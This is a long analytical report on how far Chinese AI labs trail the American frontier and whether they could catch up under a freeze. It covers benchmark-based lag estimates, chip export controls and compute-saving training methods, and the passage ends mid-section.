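# Would Chinese AI labs catch up if the frontier were frozen?

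## What are fast followers, and what would a freeze stop?

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. In 2026, American companies are at the frontier, and several Chinese developers reach each new level some months later. A freeze is any agreed or imposed limit that stops the frontier from advancing, and a pause is a temporary freeze. If no one could train a stronger model than today's best, would the labs some months behind catch up? The answer affects whether China would want an agreement to freeze the frontier and whether the United States would accept one.

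A moving frontier keeps followers behind even when they do well. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it had fallen to ninth. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* attributes the drop to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. If a freeze had prevented those newer models, K3 would have stayed third, and Moonshot could have spent the summer catching up with the two models above it.

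Developers in Moonshot's position are fast followers, meaning they reach each new capability level soon after the leader, at lower cost, and partly by learning from the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from 2025, describes fast following as a national plan. In this account, China is working to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. In the meantime it accepts weaker models and relies on smuggled chips and American advances to hold the gap to one or two years. It then tries to win on applications by putting its weaker models into robots, drones and weapons while the stronger American models are still answering questions in data centres. The essay draws mostly on personal conversations, so it is one observer's reading of Chinese strategy. It also says that the Chinese do not really believe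 in superintelligence. That fits poorly with Alibaba's position a year later, when the company had made artificial general intelligence its primary goal, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

### The Chinese developers

Four Chinese developers matter most here, and they differ in what they release publicly. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it, while a closed model is available only through a service that its developer controls.

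DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. It has since raised a lot of outside money, but its head, Liang Wenfeng, remains in control and most of the new investors have no vote, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. In late November 2026, the newest Pro model on the release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2025) was V4-Pro, from August, and the newest model of any kind was an October revision of the cheaper V4.1-Flash. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that the original V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and open weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

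Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, is an e-commerce group with its own cloud business and chip designer. Its Qwen series is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. Its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November and has 2.4 trillion parameters. Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, it is closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), though Alibaba has promised open versions of smaller models in the series.

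In October, Moonshot AI replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. In early November, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began as a spin-off of Tsinghua University. It launched its flagship GLM-5.4 on 23 November through a paid subscription, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The company says it will publish the weights after it finishes its safety work, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* notes that it has set no date. Z.ai also says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size, but it had published no benchmark results to support this at launch.

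In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) wrote in March that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. That was accurate in the spring, but these autumn releases complicate it. Moonshot and DeepSeek still fit the description, while Alibaba's flagship does not and Z.ai's is closed for now. A lab short of chips has a commercial reason to publish its weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity. With the weights public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Publication is irreversible, so whatever weights are public on the day a freeze begins stay available to every follower.

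### Where computation enters

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The result is called a base model. The second stage, post-training, usually combines reinforcement learning with other refinements. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

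Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. According to Luong, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model, has one trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If those figures are right, the rule implies that only about 70 billion of its parameters are active for each token. The largest American figure in the same comparison is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, about 33 times the figure for Qwen3-Max.

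Reinforcement learning also takes computation, much of it to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and it can make a model more capable without a new round of pre-training. Moonshot says it upgraded K3 to K3.1 Pro by using far more computation in post-training. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from about 56% to 61%. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* takes that figure from a company statement and reports no outside confirmation. If Moonshot's description is accurate, a freeze that counted only pre-training would not have stopped this upgrade.

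Inference needs chips for as long as people use the model, and developers can also use more computation during inference instead of making the model larger. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice in each pass, which gives it more depth without more parameters, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Chips that are good enough for inference may not be good enough for training. UDN's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* reports Deutsche Bank's estimate that DeepSeek can serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips at a high profit margin, along with the bank's view that large-scale pre-training still depends on leading foreign hardware. Alibaba disputes the view about pre-training, at least for itself. Its chief executive said in November that the Qwen team was already training its next model on Alibaba's own chips, but OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는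 4가지 방식* notes that he gave neither the scale nor the performance.

A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a better method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a lab with a third of the chips can do what the leader did before. A follower can find such methods itself or take them from others.

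One way a follower can take a leader's advances is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies commonly do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's reasoning to train a set of much smaller models that were cheaper to run. Distillation is controversial because US agencies accuse Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models without permission, an accusation Beijing rejects. Diffusion is the broader term for all the ways a leader's advances reach a follower, which also include publications, staff who change employers, open-weight models and theft.

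A freeze would stop new advances at the frontier. Unless its terms went further, it would not withdraw the advances already in circulation, which are the ones a follower needs. Other labs have already built everything between the follower's level and the frontier, so the follower knows these advances are possible, though it may not know how to reproduce them and secrecy can make rediscovery slow.

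### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

People often say that a lab is "six months behind" and infer that it would draw level after a six-month pause. That inference needs an extra assumption. Imagine a capability scale on which the leader gains one point a month. The leader stands at 150 today and the follower at 144. Three quantities describe the situation:

- The lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The leader passed 144 six months ago, so the lag is six months.
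- The capability gap is the difference in scores today, six points.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 150 if the leader stopped there.

The first two are facts about the past and present. The third depends on how fast the follower moves after the leader has stopped. At one point a month it needs six months, the same as the lag. At half a point a month it needs a year, and at one and a half points it needs four months. In general, with steady speeds,

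catch-up time = capability gap ÷ follower's speed = lag × (leader's former speed ÷ follower's speed)

If the leader keeps going and both gain a point a month, the lag stays at six months. A constant lag therefore shows that a follower can match the leader's pace while the leader is still producing things to learn from, but not how fast the follower would progress without them. The follower reaches parity when the capability gap is too small to matter for the use in question, even if it isn't zero. A gap that is trivial for customer service might be decisive in cyber operations.

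Policy also affects the follower's speed, and there was an example in autumn 2026. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, says that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad. Z.ai may delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, until 2027. If each Moonshot release brought the same gain as before, doubling the interval would halve the company's speed, and the six-month lag in the earlier example would take twelve months to close. These schedules are expectations that actual releases have not yet tested, and they come from companies that have rivals and regulators to consider.

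### Export controls and the calls to slow down

The policy behind those delays is a set of US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls mainly target hardware for training frontier models. The United States also restricts exports to particular organisations through its Entity List, to which it added Z.ai in January 2025. Smuggling weakens the controls. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only ten times as much if it continued at its usual rate. Chinese labs could also get around the controls by renting American chips in foreign data centres, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires them to obtain a licence to use more than the equivalent of 750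 of Nvidia's H100 chips. GSMinfo reports that the same rules tighten licensing for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the letter and found that the first claim has empirical support, with much uncertainty, while the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The evidence that automation has already sped up progress is mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its recent models are on a steeper trend,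 but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

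No freeze is in force, and neither the letter nor the essay nor the dialogue obliges anyone to stop. "Pacing" need not mean a freeze. In IFP's version, governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and computation into safety work or wider use of existing AI. IFP adds that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, in which case the frontier would move away from followers more quickly than before. In the same report, IFP recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. Only a true freeze would give followers a fixed target. Even then, much would depend on whether it was a cap, which limits the computation used to train one model and leaves other research free, or a halt, which stops all work meant to raise capability.

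## How far behind are the Chinese labs?

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese labs anywhere from almost level with American ones to about nine months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported two of these estimates in June. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead. Stanford's claim drew on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In March, the best American model there was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. On tests that score models on difficult tasks, Chinese models mostly lag by four to eight months.

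### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has the longest record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number per model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch assumes that each model has an underlying capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the values that best reproduce the observed scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, and a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. On this scale GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

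Epoch AI used the index to compare the two countries, with scores for models released from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the best American model had been no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every frontier model in the period was American, and by the end of it no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

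Epoch AI later compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, with an average capability gap of eight points. This is nearly a comparison between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models had open weights and the American frontier models did not. But it groups any American open-weight models with the Chinese ones and leaves out closed Chinese models. That omission has mattered more since Alibaba and Z.ai launched their closed flagships in November.

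The two results of this comparison, four months and eight points, don't seem to fit together. In September, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that speed,

8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months per year ≈ 7 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. For the four-month figure, it re-estimated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model ranked higher in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, since an open model fails only if the data clearly show it is worse. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

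The conversion from points to months also assumes that the frontier rises in a straight line, but it jumps with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the data for this comparison. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the frontier past that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 lagged by five months. It was 6.1 points below the best American model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the capability gap to 7.8 points. At 14 points a year, the gap went from 5.3 months to 6.6 months, although the lag had grown by only three days.

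For a freeze, the points matter more than the months, because catch-up time depends on the capability gap.

### Government tests

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method resembles Epoch's but works at the level of single tasks. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

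p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model has an even chance at tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave the five fields equal weight and chose the benchmarks before it saw any results. It reports capability on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

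DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two assessments used different tests, and V4 Pro did worst on some that DeepSeek had not reported. On three public sets of competition mathematics, it scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. On a non-public set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46% against 79%.

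Tuning to public benchmarks would produce this pattern, because it raises scores on those benchmarks more than it raises ability. Another cause is that scores on easy tests approach the maximum, so two models can both score 96% and still differ widely on harder work.

Epoch's data are consistent with CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro, which scores 149.2 in the September edition of the index, just below GPT-5. But Epoch gives 151.0 to Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier and had a lag of about five months. CAISI said only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far, so its eight-month estimate may describe DeepSeek better than China as a whole. The leading Chinese lab also changes often. In November 2025, CAISI had said the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which also trailed the leading American models.

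CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it performed like GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it performed like Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

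*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. It reports a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in software. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

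It also cautions that the four-month figure is weak evidence of how soon an open model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had ever seen, and the models GLM-5.2 had matched came from before those jumps.

### What votes measure

Arena gives the smallest gaps. Its ratings come from human votes and also use an Elo scale, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a lead in points is easier to interpret than a percentage lead. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 was second on Arena's web development leaderboard in June with 1,593 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,654. Under the usual Elo formula, a 61-point difference means voters would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time. If the leader's rating in March was around 1,500, Stanford's 2.7% is about 40 points,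 or a preference of about 56%.

Arena voters can ask for anything, and both models can probably handle many of their requests. Voters can judge whether a web page looks good, but few could check a long proof or test a software exploit. The Arena result may be more useful than CAISI's to someone choosing a model for ordinary work. But it is weak evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most to governments worried about cyber operations or automated research.

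### Kimi K3 and the months after

Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the strongest case for convergence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it went straight to first place in Arena's front-end coding tests, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated above Opus 4.8 for general text. In the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

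scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. The analyst accepted that K3's coding was comparable with the American frontier but rejected the broader claim, and then calculated the lag in two ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, which weights everyday coding and agentic tasks heavily, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The choice of index alone made a difference of about three months.

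Epoch later put K3 at 157.3. The table uses Epoch's scores up to mid-August to give the lag on five days when a new top-scoring Chinese model came out. Each lag runs from the release of the first American model with a higher score. Some scores differ by a point or two from those in Epoch's earlier comparison because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results arrive.

| Release date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Capability gap (ECI points) | Lag (months) |
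|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The lag shortened over these months, but the capability gap widened until May and then narrowed sharply with K3. Measuring the lag on release days also understates how far behind the Chinese labs usually are, because the lag grows every day until the next Chinese advance. The day before K3 came out, it was about seven months. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of about seven to three months.

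K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on none of the 41 flaws, while the top American models achieved it on 20 on average. These results were preliminary and covered few benchmarks,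 but the gap is too large to be an accident of scoring. The institutes did not estimate how many months it represents.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models trailed Claude models by three to five points in comparisons from February to August, and by 18 points in late November. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 and Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In June, GLM-5.2 was five points behind Opus 4.8. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth, though the drop in rank doesn't show how many points ahead the newer models were. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

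The three-point and 18-point gaps aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two measurements. K3 scored 60 in August, and its successor, which Moonshot says is better, scored 47 in November, so the newer scale is plainly harsher. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. The change of method can't easily explain the whole difference, though. The top American score rose by two points despite the harsher scale, and American labs had released several stronger models since August.

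The same article says that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, a projection based on tighter chip controls and American defences against distillation. It also cites a smaller measured gap of six to seven months, which Epoch found between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 has come out since. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The November evidence therefore suggests that the gap has widened somewhat since the summer, but it doesn't yet show a lag outside the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

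### Unreleased models and tuned scores

All these lags run from one public release to another, but a lab has a model before it releases it. The true lag is

measured lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

where holding time is the period between having a capability and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the two delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks that American labs wait longer, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add a month. Chinese labs sometimes hold models back as well. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks.

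The estimated lag can change by up to three and a half months depending on the starting date chosen for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, with restricted access, and released the related Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Leaving out restricted models also changes the estimate. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so a comparison limited to public models would have missed almost half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the frontier.

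A hidden model affects the capability gap more than the lag. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, above K3's 157.3. The public frontier passed K3's level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting instead from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview would lengthen K3's lag by just nine days, and only if that early version was as good as the later one. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training the successors to their public models. If so, the frontier was further above K3 than outsiders could measure, but the date it passed K3's level was the same.

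For that reason scaling01 also asked how long China would need to reach Mythos Preview's level. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's own trend gave December 2026. Both forecasts assumed that earlier rates of progress would continue and used K3's preliminary score, which was almost two points too low.

Tuning to benchmarks can hide part of the gap. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the August model, describes such tuning as standard across the industry, with many labs buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Tuning therefore biases the comparison only to the extent that Chinese labs do more of it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro,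 it hides at most roughly six months of the gap. The model lagged by two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and by eight on CAISI's, and some of that difference comes from the choice of subjects.

### Convergence or a steady distance?

Epoch's scores also show how long Chinese labs took to surpass a level set by an American lab. They took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, seven for OpenAI's o1 (from December 2024), nine for o3, eight for GPT-5, six for Gemini 3 Pro and seven for GPT-5.2 Pro. For the five later models, the delay stayed between six and nine months, even though the frontier has moved faster since reasoning models appeared.

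Chinese labs have stayed a roughly steady distance behind a fast-moving frontier, though the gap was smaller than usual for a few weeks after K3. They have not caught up on any broad measure of difficult tasks, and K3 was far behind in cybersecurity. The autumn figures suggest a wider gap, but the index has changed and there are few new measurements, so it is too early to call that a trend.

If a freeze had begun on one of the release days in the table, the best Chinese lab would have been between five and eight ECI points behind public American models. It would probably have been further behind the models that American labs had trained but not released.

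## How have they kept up with fewer chips?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of American computing power. One reason is that a single training run needs far fewer chips than a country owns. The labs have also cut the computation each run takes, mostly with methods they have published, and they have learned from American models.

### The compute gap

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two clusters with the same count can perform quite differently.

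Estimates of how much more AI compute the United States has than China range from five times to more than twenty times. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in the United States and 15% in China as of 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner rather than location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. King (2026) projected in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese-owned compute in 2026 would be less than 5% of the American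 total.

Smuggling and renting make all of these figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million. King calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to the compute China owns.

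Training one model depends on how many good chips a single lab can connect and keep busy for a few months, not on the national total. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares chips to production lines: a manufacturer with few of them can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many or experiment much. He estimated that the US had roughly ten times as much total compute as China in 2025. He still expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest goes to serving users and testing ideas, where a shortage is more noticeable.

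The compute gap between American and Chinese labs is about as wide as the gap between the two countries. AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute in 2024 and DeepSeek had barely 1%. A country can narrow the gap between labs by giving most of its chips to one project, and the group assumes in its forecast that China will do this.

The largest Chinese sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, 81,000 is a lot of compute for one run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the peak. In 90 days the whole site could therefore perform

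81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is half the estimate for Grok 4 and about 17 times the figure for Qwen3-Max. Huawei is unlikely to give one customer the whole site for three months, and its Ascend chips may not reach 40% in practice. But the calculation suggests that China has enough chips for much larger training runs than its labs have reported, if it concentrates them.

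Getting more chips is harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte, which gives it about 100 times as much compute. Nvidia's next chip is also much faster than Huawei's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, while Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's Rubin 35 × 10¹⁵ in dense workloads.

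Some Chinese companies say they can train on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

### The rental curbs of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese lab could avoid many of these problems by renting Nvidia chips abroad. The 19 November licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricts such rentals.

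According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to 750 H100s. The count covers one data centre or several that are linked and operate as one. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner changes their use.

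On the assumptions used for Horinger, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take such a cluster four months. Qwen3-Max would take 19 months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might halve both times. A lab that stayed within the threshold could therefore run experiments, train small models and slowly repeat a 2024 flagship, but could hardly train a current one. It could rent several unlinked clusters, each below the limit, but these would suit experiments and inference better than one large training run, because the chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly.

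Reports of the rule's effects rest on anonymous sources. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. It instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai still hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

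Tom's Hardware blames Z.ai's delay more on chips. The missed November release is hard to attribute to the rule, which took effect only on 19 November. Operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences, so any effect on training should appear mostly in 2027.

Moonshot has more to lose because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A source told Reuters that capacity within China could not replace those providers, and that Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. The Business Times cites a report that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, where the same licensing threshold applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

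### How the labs save computation

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. An attention block lets every token draw on the tokens before it. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and in a large model it holds most of the parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation in the second part. They replace the one large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 256 experts in most layers, plus one that processes every token. A small network called a router scores the 256 experts for each token, the layer runs the eight with the highest scores, and it adds up their results. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule

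6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model of the same total size, which would use every parameter for every token, would have taken 18 times as much compute. It would probably have been better too, so 18 overstates the saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adopts published estimates of about a twofold saving at equal performance.

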